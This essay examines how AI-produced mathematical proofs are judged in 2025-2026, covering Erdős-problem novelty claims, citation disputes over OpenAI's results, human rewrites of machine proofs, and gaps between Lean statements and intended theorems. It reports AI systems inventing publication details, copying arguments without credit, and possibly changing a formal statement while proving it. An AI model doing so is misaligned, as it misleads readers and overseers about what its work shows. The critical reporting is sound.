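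Readers can ask another model to look for errors in a proof, then check what it finds. The model's approval is weak evidence, as the two bad proofs at the 2026 IMO showed. A specific objection is more useful because a person can check it against the step in question. In the study of AI proofs of Euclid, mathematicians confirmed nearly all the errors the automated judge reported.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses First Proof's referee reports to test whether models can locate the errors in flawed proofs. For each error the referees found, the test records the exact passage and a description of the fault, which shows whether a model found the real mistake or only gave the proof a low mark. The researchers let the models search the web but blocked the First Proof website and GitHub, and checked the lists of sites visited to make sure that no model had looked up the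 referees' reports.

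## Deciding whether a result is new and whose ideas it uses

A correct proof can be less of an achievement than it seems. Someone may have published the answer already, the question as worded may be easier than the one mathematicians wanted to settle, or the key idea may be somebody else's. Checking each step will not reveal these problems, so a judge also has to know the literature, the history of the question, and sometimes how the machine found its argument.

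### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started his website of Erdős problems in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems mathematicians had solved. Erdős had scattered his problems across more than a thousand papers and many letters. By the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 as open.

That month, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across Problem 339, which looked too straightforward to still be open. He asked ChatGPT instead of searching Google as he would have in the past, and its answer cited a published solution, he recalled in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial results on others.

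Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His reply, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post.

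Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had presented answers from the internet as its own. That seems unfair, because the model's response to Sawhney had mentioned a reference. An executive made the false claim of novelty when summarizing other people's work.

The searches themselves were useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a paper from the following month, reports that GPT-5 also found partial progress in the literature on ten other problems and corrected a misprint in Problem 1041. According to the paper, "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. This is weak evidence that no solution exists, especially for a minor problem that few people have studied.

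### Why published answers are hard to find

A paper can solve an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős. Google's Gemini found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled Problem 1089, apparently without the paper's authors realizing it. Answers can also appear outside research papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO.

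Even careful enthusiasts sometimes mistook a known result for a new one. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof for Erdős Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved autonomously before any person. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked the site's users to search the literature more carefully.

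According to Quanta Magazine, he and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 in January, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. No search can prove that a result is new, since a single overlooked paper could show otherwise, but a claim of novelty becomes more credible as more people look for earlier work and find none.

Surveys and benchmarks also have difficulty deciding whether a result is new. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists many open problems that papers claim to have solved with AI, but does not treat the list as a definitive count of solved problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, dropped a group theory problem after a second review found that the answer was already in the literature.

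### Questions that were easier than intended

Problem 124 shows how much can depend on a small detail of wording. It concerns numbers whose digits in some base d are all 0 or 1, which means they are sums of different powers of d. Suppose the bases are all at least 3 and the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of such numbers, using at most one from each base.

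Bases 3, 4 and 7 satisfy the condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers, in order, are

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, …

Each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it. For example, the entries before 16 add up to 26. This condition is enough for sums of the entries to make every whole number. If the earlier entries can make every whole number from 0 to S, and the next entry x is at most S + 1, then adding x makes every whole number up to S + x.

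The same argument works for any allowed bases. When the next entry is x, the list already contains every smaller power of each base d, and these add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so x is never too large.

In late 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle solved this version, which was the one on Bloom's site. A harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues, leaves out the power 1 and requires the bases to have no common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the list then begins 3, 4, 7, so neither 1 nor 2 can be made from it and the argument fails at the first step. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the wording of Problem 124 as flawed and its solution as a trivial reduction to the literature.

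*OpenFrontiers* rejected a famous problem, Vaught's conjecture, for a similar reason. The conjecture says, roughly, that the number of countable models of a theory in logic is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which mathematicians can neither prove nor disprove from the usual axioms, says that no size lies between these two. Anyone who assumes it can immediately deduce this form of the conjecture without learning anything about models.

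Terence Tao started a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions that AI produced from those it found in the literature and from known proofs that it formalized or rewrote. It also distinguishes full solutions from partial and incorrect ones. An entry can change category if someone finds an earlier paper. By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved since October, mostly through literature searches, according to Scientific American. Models had produced original proofs with little human input in at least two cases.

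The record depends on people updating it. When Jiang and colleagues consulted it in early September, its latest data were from 30 June. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős problem community to focus on his own work.

### What Gemini's 200 answers were worth

The Gemini study by Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind gives the clearest count of answers that fail for each reason. The team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on 700 problems marked as open on Bloom's site. An AI verifier narrowed the output to 212 candidate answers. Mathematicians on the team graded these, selected 27 for closer study, and consulted outside experts on some of the difficult cases. They reached a clear verdict on 200 answers.

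| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended, but already published | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct as intended and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

The logic was sound in 63 answers, but 59 of those were either not new or did not solve the intended problem. Far more of the 59 fell short because the question was misread or badly worded than because the result had already been published.

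The last two rows have changed. On 5 February, the team reclassified Problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, and the paper's abstract then listed five apparently new solutions and eight already published ones. Quanta Magazine later counted four and nine. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include answers that the system found in the literature.

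Aletheia's answer to Problem 1105 was little more than a citation of two papers, one for each half of the question. One of the papers was an unpublished manuscript that Bloom's page already mentioned, and Aletheia invented publication details for it. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had remained open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

Problem 75 had an earlier proof, and its wording was flawed. It asks for a network that needs uncountably many colours if linked nodes must have different colours, although every finite part of it contains a large set of nodes with no links between them. Another of the company's models solved a stronger version, using a network whose nodes are pairs (x, y), with x before y in some ordering, and whose links join (x, y) to (y, z).

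Any n nodes of this network include at least n/4 with no links between them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each coordinate goes into a group A, and we keep only the nodes whose first coordinate is in A and whose second is not. No two of these nodes can be linked, because the coordinate they shared would have to be both inside and outside A. Each node is kept with probability 1/4, so n/4 are kept on average, and some choice of A keeps at least that many.

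The team later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, which the model had not cited. The researchers had difficulty telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the proof or reproduced it from its training material. They call the latter risk "subconscious plagiarism".

Outside experts then pointed out that the problem should also limit the number of nodes to the smallest uncountable infinity. Bloom had copied the question accurately, but Erdős had left out this condition in one of his own papers. The model's network has too many nodes, so it does not solve the intended problem.

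### Whose proof was it?

In First Proof's June test, the organizers knew that the problems were new, but they could not prevent the systems from borrowing old ideas. The clearest example is Problem 2, by Richard Schwartz of Brown University, a variant of a question about Möbius bands, which are strips of paper joined end to end after a half twist. In a 2025 paper, Schwartz proved that a smooth paper band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a conjecture from 1977. His First Proof problem replaces the paper with triangles whose sides change length, so a system could not just quote his theorem.

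Schwartz finds two straight segments across the strip that end up in the same plane and at right angles after folding, like the strokes of a T. He calls the segments bends and the arrangement a T-pattern. He then gets the bound by comparing the folded band with the flat strip.

All three passing solutions adapted this argument. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, using his terms and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it. Moonshot used the same labels and did not cite him either, as one referee had complained. ChatGPT cited him only as background for the second half of its proof, although it was the first half that followed his. The four matching labels and two coined terms are hard to explain by chance.

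Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such work would be accused of plagiarism, and that a journal would probably reject ProofCouncil's version immediately. It still passed with minor revisions because the organizers had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof over its citations. Momus's proof cited Schwartz's theorem in the half where it belonged but was rejected. It treated the theorem as if it covered the new problem, which would have made the problem trivial.

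Because the solutions borrowed from Schwartz's proof, the three passes are good evidence that AI systems can adapt a recent proof to a new setting, which is useful, but not that they could have found the proof's main idea. Schwartz wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years. He had spent about four years, on and off, on the original.

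In Problem 1, on computability theory, Moonshot and ChatGPT both did not cite work by Dan Turetsky that used similar arguments. The referees called this a serious oversight if the systems had come across the work, which they thought reasonably likely because the title of one of Turetsky's papers shares keywords with the problem. Overall, the referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions and at least eight of ChatGPT's ten.

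### The misconduct charge of August 2026

OpenAI announced its ten mathematical results on 1 August 2026. Within days, some mathematicians accused the company of research misconduct. The dispute involves three complaints that are easy to confuse: that the publicity overstated how new the results were, that the manuscript failed to credit an earlier argument, and that the model may have used work from its training material without anyone knowing.

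The complaint about publicity is well supported. Willison (2026) recorded the original announcement that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". This claim was misleading about one of the most striking results, the construction of a non-sofic group.

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. For example, the whole numbers form a sofic group under addition. Rotations of 100 points around a circle can imitate the numbers from −10 to 10, with each number a moving every point a places. Moving by 3 and then by 4 is the same as moving by 7, and only 0 leaves the points where they were. For more than 25 years, nobody had found a group that was not sofic.

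The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics (2026), where Gábor Kun works, explains how the new proof depends on his research:

1. Kun had shown that if finite networks imitate a group with a certain rigidity property, they split into well-connected pieces after a negligible change.
2. Kun and Andreas Thom had shown that a good imitation on a single such piece places strong restrictions on other groups that commute with the rigid one.
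3. OpenAI's model, Astra, found a way to match the separate pieces and extract a single one, so that the theorem of Kun and Thom applied.
4. It then chose a group that violates the restrictions, which gives a contradiction if every group is sofic.

The two earlier papers appeared in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that they showed mathematicians had not been stuck. He blamed OpenAI's publicity rather than the manuscript, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas. The Rényi Institute confirms that the manuscript names both results as its principal inputs. Thom called the new argument creative and elementary.

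OpenAI has since changed its announcement. OpenAI now says that each result resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University complained that OpenAI's proof about packing spheres in high dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as new without citing that paper. Miller called the company's disregard for earlier work deliberate and systematic, and said it pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI's manuscript cites later papers that Miller co-wrote, but as background on sphere packing, which would not give him credit for the argument he says it used.

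An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company planned small updates to the paper that week. The reply did not address Miller's specific charge, which was not about correctness. The Lean files released with the results could not show who had thought of the argument first.

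Whether a missing citation amounts to misconduct depends partly on intent. US federal rules, for example, require a finding that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The careful attribution in the sofic chapter makes it less likely that OpenAI set out to hide its sources throughout. But it does not excuse an omission in another chapter, particularly since OpenAI has the staff to check.

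Other researchers whose work the model extended were less critical. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had mixed feelings about seeing the model solve one of his favourite problems, but was pleased that its proof started where his 2016 paper had stopped. According to MathWorld, Fournier-Facio, Kun and Thom had all posted follow-up papers on non-sofic groups by 20 August. Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that the question of credit came up again in September over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

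### What the model had seen

The complaint about training material is the hardest to judge, because comparing an announcement with the literature, or a proof with an earlier paper, doesn't show how a model arrived at an argument. OpenAI published the model's narration of its thinking for each result. Yuen found the narration for his problem interesting but opaque, because it jumped from the statement of the problem to the crucial idea.

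Running a model without internet access does not establish whether the ideas in its proofs are new. After the August announcement, Levent Alpöge ran Anthropic's Claude Fable on the same ten problems without internet access, and it solved five within 24 hours. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Alpöge thought only one of the five proofs used essentially the same argument as OpenAI's. Without internet access, Fable is unlikely to have copied OpenAI's new proofs, but it could still have drawn on any older paper in its training data.

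The company that built a model could search the training data for a particular paper. Finding it would show that the model had probably seen the argument, but not that the model had used it. A stronger test would be to train a second model without the paper and see whether it still found the proof, but this would be far too expensive to do routinely.

However, authors can give proper credit without knowing the answer. Mathematicians expect one another to cite an earlier appearance of an argument even if they found it independently. People who publish a machine's proof can follow the same rule by searching for earlier versions of its main steps and citing what they find.

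## Turning a machine's argument into one that people understand

Mathematicians have to identify a proof's main steps before they can credit the sources of those steps. They often do so by rewriting the argument, which also tests whether they have understood it. The best-documented example is the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians had rewritten the proof by the time OpenAI announced the counterexample on 20 May 2026. They published their version with a personal comment from each.

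### The bound that fell

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance between grid points and shrinking the grid until that distance became 1.

For example, 5 = 1² + 2², so a point in the middle of a grid has eight others at distance √5. The number 65, or 5 × 13, equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so 16 points lie at distance √65. For 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105, there are 32. Multiplying by a new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours, but the grid must also be large enough to contain the longer distance. Including a prime p multiplies the number of points needed by about p, so each doubling requires enlarging the grid by a larger factor than the last.

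This gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed number greater than 1. The model's counterexample gives ever larger sets with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number (OpenAI, 2026). The best known upper bound is still a constant times n^(4/3), proved in 1984.

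### Fixed primes in larger number systems

Terence Tao gave perhaps the easiest explanation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, a July 2026 post on his blog, What's new. If the primes are all of size about T, the exponent is roughly 1 + log 2/log T. Erdős needed more and more primes, so T had to grow. The counterexample keeps the same primes and uses a larger number system to get more doublings from each.

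A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 101 is not prime, because it equals (10 + i)(10 − i). It splits further if we include √5, √13 and other suitable square roots. In a system of degree D, where specifying a number takes D whole numbers, 101 can split into D factors that form D/2 mirror-image pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(D/2) combinations, each of which ideally produces a step of the same length. The number of points needed grows like 101^(D/2). Both quantities grow exponentially in D, so the exponent stays above 1 however large D becomes.

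Two losses could cancel this gain. Some combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number in the system, and the numbers themselves may be too sparse. The model used a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s to find an infinite tower of number systems in which both losses stay limited.

The proof still has to turn these numbers into finitely many points. Changing the signs of the square roots gives several versions of each number. The proof keeps only numbers whose versions are all within a fixed size, and plots one version of each. In the chosen systems, a step of length 1 in one version has length 1 in all of them. A number well inside the size limit therefore stays within it after any such step, which gives it many neighbours at distance 1.

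### What the rewriting changed

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof inside OpenAI. Sellke and Sawhney then asked Daniel Litt to check it, because he knew the theory of these towers. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

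The rewritten proof appeared in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood. Some of them checked the proof more closely than others, and Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail.

The paper gives no total for the hours they spent. It cites Bloom's page on the problem as accessed on 9 May, so some of the work probably began at least 11 days before the announcement. Litt recalls that he was soon convinced the proof was correct, and then spent much of the following weekend on possible improvements.

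The complete argument now takes about four pages, for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Sawin contributed the biggest simplification. The model's proof used many primes once each, so it had to control how all of them split while keeping the tower infinite. After reading it, Sawin saw that a single prime was enough if the argument used high powers of its factors. The authors also built the tower in steps of degree 2 instead of degree 3, which simplified the notation. They never found out why the model had used 3.

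They also noticed that the model had balanced the number of primes against the size of the tower more carefully than necessary. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already shown how to build such towers with infinitely many suitable primes.

The new version includes an example that a reader can partly check by hand. It uses the prime 101 and a tower that starts from the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33. For 101 to split completely at this first stage, with i included, each of those five numbers, and −1, must differ from a square by a multiple of 101. Suitable squares are 45² = 2,025 for 5, 35² = 1,225 for 13, 44² = 1,936 for 17, 18² = 324 for 21, 29² = 841 for 33 and 10² = 100 for −1. The tower is endless if its symmetry group has at most g²/4 relations, where g is the number of generators. This group has five generators and at most six relations, which is within the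 limit of 6.25, so the tower is endless.

Because the example is so simple, it gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture but far from the best possible. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised the exponent to 1.014, and by July the record was about 1.0358.

Rewriting can expose gaps, because an author who restates a lemma has to understand why each condition is there. Alon and colleagues state their lemma about steps of length 1 for a broad class of number systems, then explain that it is useful only in those where length 1 in one version means length 1 in every version. If the model had overlooked this condition, they would probably have noticed it at this point, but Bloom says the original proof was completely valid. The main omission, as Wood pointed out, was that the model's paper did not properly cite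 closely related work. The rewritten paper discusses that work.

### How surprising the authors found it

Alon was surprised that the conjecture was false, and called the construction elegant and clever. Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that the construction generalized Erdős's grid in a way that looked natural in hindsight. He wrote that to find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture Erdős believed, persist with other number systems and know the theory of towers.

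Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin explained that fixing any suitable number system and letting the distance grow gives essentially Erdős's bound again, so the usual calculations gave no sign that changing the system would help.

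Shankar had never seen the problem before. He called the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious, and noted that keeping the primes fixed while varying the number system is familiar in parts of number theory. Wang wrote that he had only now begun to appreciate the role of number theory in the problem. Litt compared the solution to those of a few other famous problems that had short, clever answers, and suspected that specialization had led mathematicians to miss some of those answers.

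Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But she saw no reason why anyone would have brought them together. Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thought proving it would have required a major new idea. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, and guessed that the model's proof needed fairly few.

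Such guesses are hard to judge fairly after the fact. Gowers had to ask Sawin for one of the hints, and Sawin knew which hint would help because he had read the solution. Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. The published record of the model's reasoning, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, is a rewritten summary, so it is also limited evidence of how the model found the route.

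### What others did with the idea

Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that any n numbers must have close to n² different sums or close to n² different products. The numbers from 1 to n, for instance, have only 2n − 1 sums but many products. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved this for real numbers before the end of May, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. Tao describes their paper as another use of the technique of raising the degree.

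Someone using Anthropic's Mythos model also found a construction that needs less number theory. It falls short of disproving the unit distance conjecture, but Tao's What's new post uses it to connect the other two:

| Construction | Number of primes | Degree of the number system | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | grows | fixed | 1 + c/log log n |
| Mythos | grows | grows | 1 + c/log log log n |
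| OpenAI | fixed | grows | 1 + c |

Seen this way, the model's construction is less of a leap. Tao could imagine people or AI finding the Mythos construction first and then refining it. Human explanations contain mistakes too. One of Tao's examples uses a prime with remainder −1 when divided by 4, but the argument needs remainder 1, as he had said earlier. A reader who understands the argument can correct this at once.

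### Simpler proofs in the autumn

On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps, and under the hypothesis no method could do better than 2^(cn) for some fixed positive c. The running time of the model's algorithm has an exponent of about n log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed positive multiple of n.

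Two days later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs. Both chose simplicity over the best bound, as Alon and colleagues had. Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's paper. He had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to study the proof with Ryan Williams.

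A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they called elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement on AI. In it, they credit themselves with the main ideas but say they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore constructions and formalize proof sketches.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the algorithm that achieves the main bound in OpenAI's paper tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, it is therefore an exhaustive search. OpenAI's paper does not mention this, and a program checking the proof would not need to report it. The theorem is still true, because it concerns growth for large n.

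OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices does about 4.8 times as much work when the matrices double in size, compared with 8 times for the schoolbook method. It had a Lean proof from the start, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Researchers still wanted versions they could read. Shpilka published one within three weeks, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (2026) mentions an independent proof by Pass.

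### The Riemann proof without a human version

Nobody had rewritten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for human readers by the end of November. Levent Alpöge released it only as Lean code, and McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no person had read all 17 million lines. Alpöge himself may not fully understand the proof, since he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Alpöge first said that he had held back a prose version because it was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. At 20 pages per working day, one person would need about 12 years to read that. Alpöge also guessed that most of it was unnecessary, so a much shorter proof may exist, but someone has to find it. Wang thought that if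 the unit distance proof had been even slightly longer, his colleagues might have been less willing to check the details.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao had argued at the International Congress that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls proof digestion. This includes explaining a result and eventually giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof".

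### Whether a checked proof needs a human version

One could answer that mathematicians already know the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that a human version of the proof would be welcome but would not add to that knowledge. Mathematicians have long relied on proofs they could not follow. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous results in his own field and trusted the authors and other readers. A successful Lean check of a correctly stated theorem is arguably better evidence than that kind of trust.

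De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take the opposite position. They define a proof as something that people can share and that helps them understand, which the Lean code does not yet do. Fortnow's examples fit this definition, because he trusted that other people had understood the proofs. But it is an awkward standard for deciding what mathematicians know. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption whether or not anyone can explain the proof. Results that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis lost their support when it was disproved, although some of their conclusions may still be true.

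Knowing that a theorem is true is often not enough to build on it. If mathematicians had learned only that the unit distance conjecture was false, they would have had no technique to apply to sums and products. Checking each step of a proof may not provide such a technique either. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours verifying an early manuscript by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". He understood the result properly only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

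Readers may also find results that nobody asked a computer to check. OpenAI's November paper showed that its matrix method has the best possible exponent. It also contained a lower bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), the bound settled a question open since the 1970s, and OpenAI did not notice until two outside mathematicians read the proof and pointed it out.

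## Reading the formal statement when a computer has checked the proof

Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can leave checking the proof to Lean. They still have to read the formal statement, because Lean only checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, which may differ from the question mathematicians wanted to settle.

### What the check covers

When Lean's kernel accepts a theorem, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, given the definitions it uses. Lean will still compile a file, with a warning, if an author writes "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a reader first checks that no "sorry" remains. Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on. Most proofs need no more than three standard ones, and an extra axiom might assume what the author was supposed to prove.

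None of this shows that the statement has the intended meaning. In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every whole number is a sum of four squares. For example, 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. Suppose someone wants to formalize a weaker claim, that some fixed number of squares is always enough. Here are two attempts:

```
theorem intended :
  ∃ k : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ a : Fin k → ℕ, n = ∑ i, a i ^ 2

theorem swapped :
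  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ k : ℕ, ∃ a : Fin k → ℕ, n = ∑ i, a i ^ 2
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The last part of each line means that n is the sum of the squares of k whole numbers.

In the first version, a single k has to work for every n. This is true for k = 4, but proving it takes some number theory. In the second version, k comes after n, so each n can have its own k. The proof is then trivial, because k = n works with all the numbers equal to 1. For example, 7 is 1² added seven times. Lean would correctly accept that proof, and someone who looked only at the compiler's output would not notice the swap. Graders of formal IMO solutions have to watch for a similar trick, an "answer" that only repeats the question.

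A formal statement can also be accurate but narrower than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. One exception refutes the conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The six manuscripts claim infinitely many exceptions, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), but the Lean check doesn't cover that claim.

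### OpenAI's Lean files of August 2026

The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 were:

1. new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space
2. much better upper bounds on the size of error-correcting codes
3. the existence of a non-sofic group
4. a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture
5. new lower bounds on the work needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant
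6. an exponential parallel repetition theorem for two-player quantum games
7. a proof that the closest vector problem, which concerns lattices, is hard even to approximate
8. the largest volume of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point
9. a lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers
10. results on two conjectures in extremal graph theory

A model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalized them. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the Lean files as they stood on 28 August. The proofs took up 20.6 MB, 379 times as much as the 55.6 KB of statements, which OpenAI had also put into 12 separate files. The file for Connes's conjecture has 223 lines, which a qualified reader could read in an afternoon.

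The statements are hard to check because they rely on 218 local definitions, which the files supply themselves instead of taking them from Mathlib. The Connes file has 22 and the non-sofic group file only three. A reader has to compare each one with the standard meaning. Suppose a file defined a prime as a number with no divisors except 1 and itself. Then 1 would count as a prime, and "every whole number has a prime factor" would be trivial to prove because 1 divides every whole number. Some local definitions are unavoidable because Mathlib doesn't contain every notion, but Kallel and El Louadi reasonably recommend using the library's version wherever there is one.

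The release's metadata lists its review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no human specialist checked the statements, though they concede that someone might have read them without recording it.

They contrast this with the unit distance counterexample in May, which they say five mathematicians turned into a readable proof within a day. The contrast in speed is misleading, because Alon and colleagues, nine mathematicians in all, had finished by the time of the announcement. However, the only review recorded in the August files was by a machine.

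### Six kinds of mismatch

Mismatches between the formal statement and the original seem uncommon in careful work, but they occur. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean. Four experts compared its output for 20 papers with the originals, two experts to a paper, and judged 473 of 494 statements faithful. The other 21 were in code that Lean had accepted and that contained no "sorry". The experts made the comparison after the proofs were finished because the system could change a statement while trying to prove it.

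A much smaller audit in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found problems in three of seven formalizations. One contained only one direction of an "if and only if", another made the probabilities in a theorem trivial, and the third had a "sorry" in its central definition.

Kallel and El Louadi sort the ways a statement can go wrong into six categories. They offer these as things to check and don't claim that the August files contain errors.

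Even Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking equal spheres, had quantifiers in the wrong order, as in the example about squares. It proves that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where c can depend on the packing. The intended version had one c for all packings. For any single packing, c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, so the limiting density is at most π/√18 either way. But the weaker version doesn't provide one radius large enough to make c/r small for every packing.

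Authors may also deliberately formalize a different statement from the usual one. Thomas Hales, who led Flyspeck, openly chose to formalize a bound for finite containers, with an error term that becomes negligible, instead of defining density as a limit. Someone then has to check, outside the proof assistant, that the usual statement follows.

Home-made definitions are a category of their own. In the August release, the file on spherical codes has 60 for just four theorems.

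A statement can also cover too narrow a range of objects. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and the Connes file's definition of property (T) considers only group actions on spaces in the same universe as the group. A group has this property if it has a finite set of elements such that, whenever the group acts by rotations on a space, possibly of infinite dimension, and these elements barely move some vector, the whole group leaves some nonzero vector fixed.

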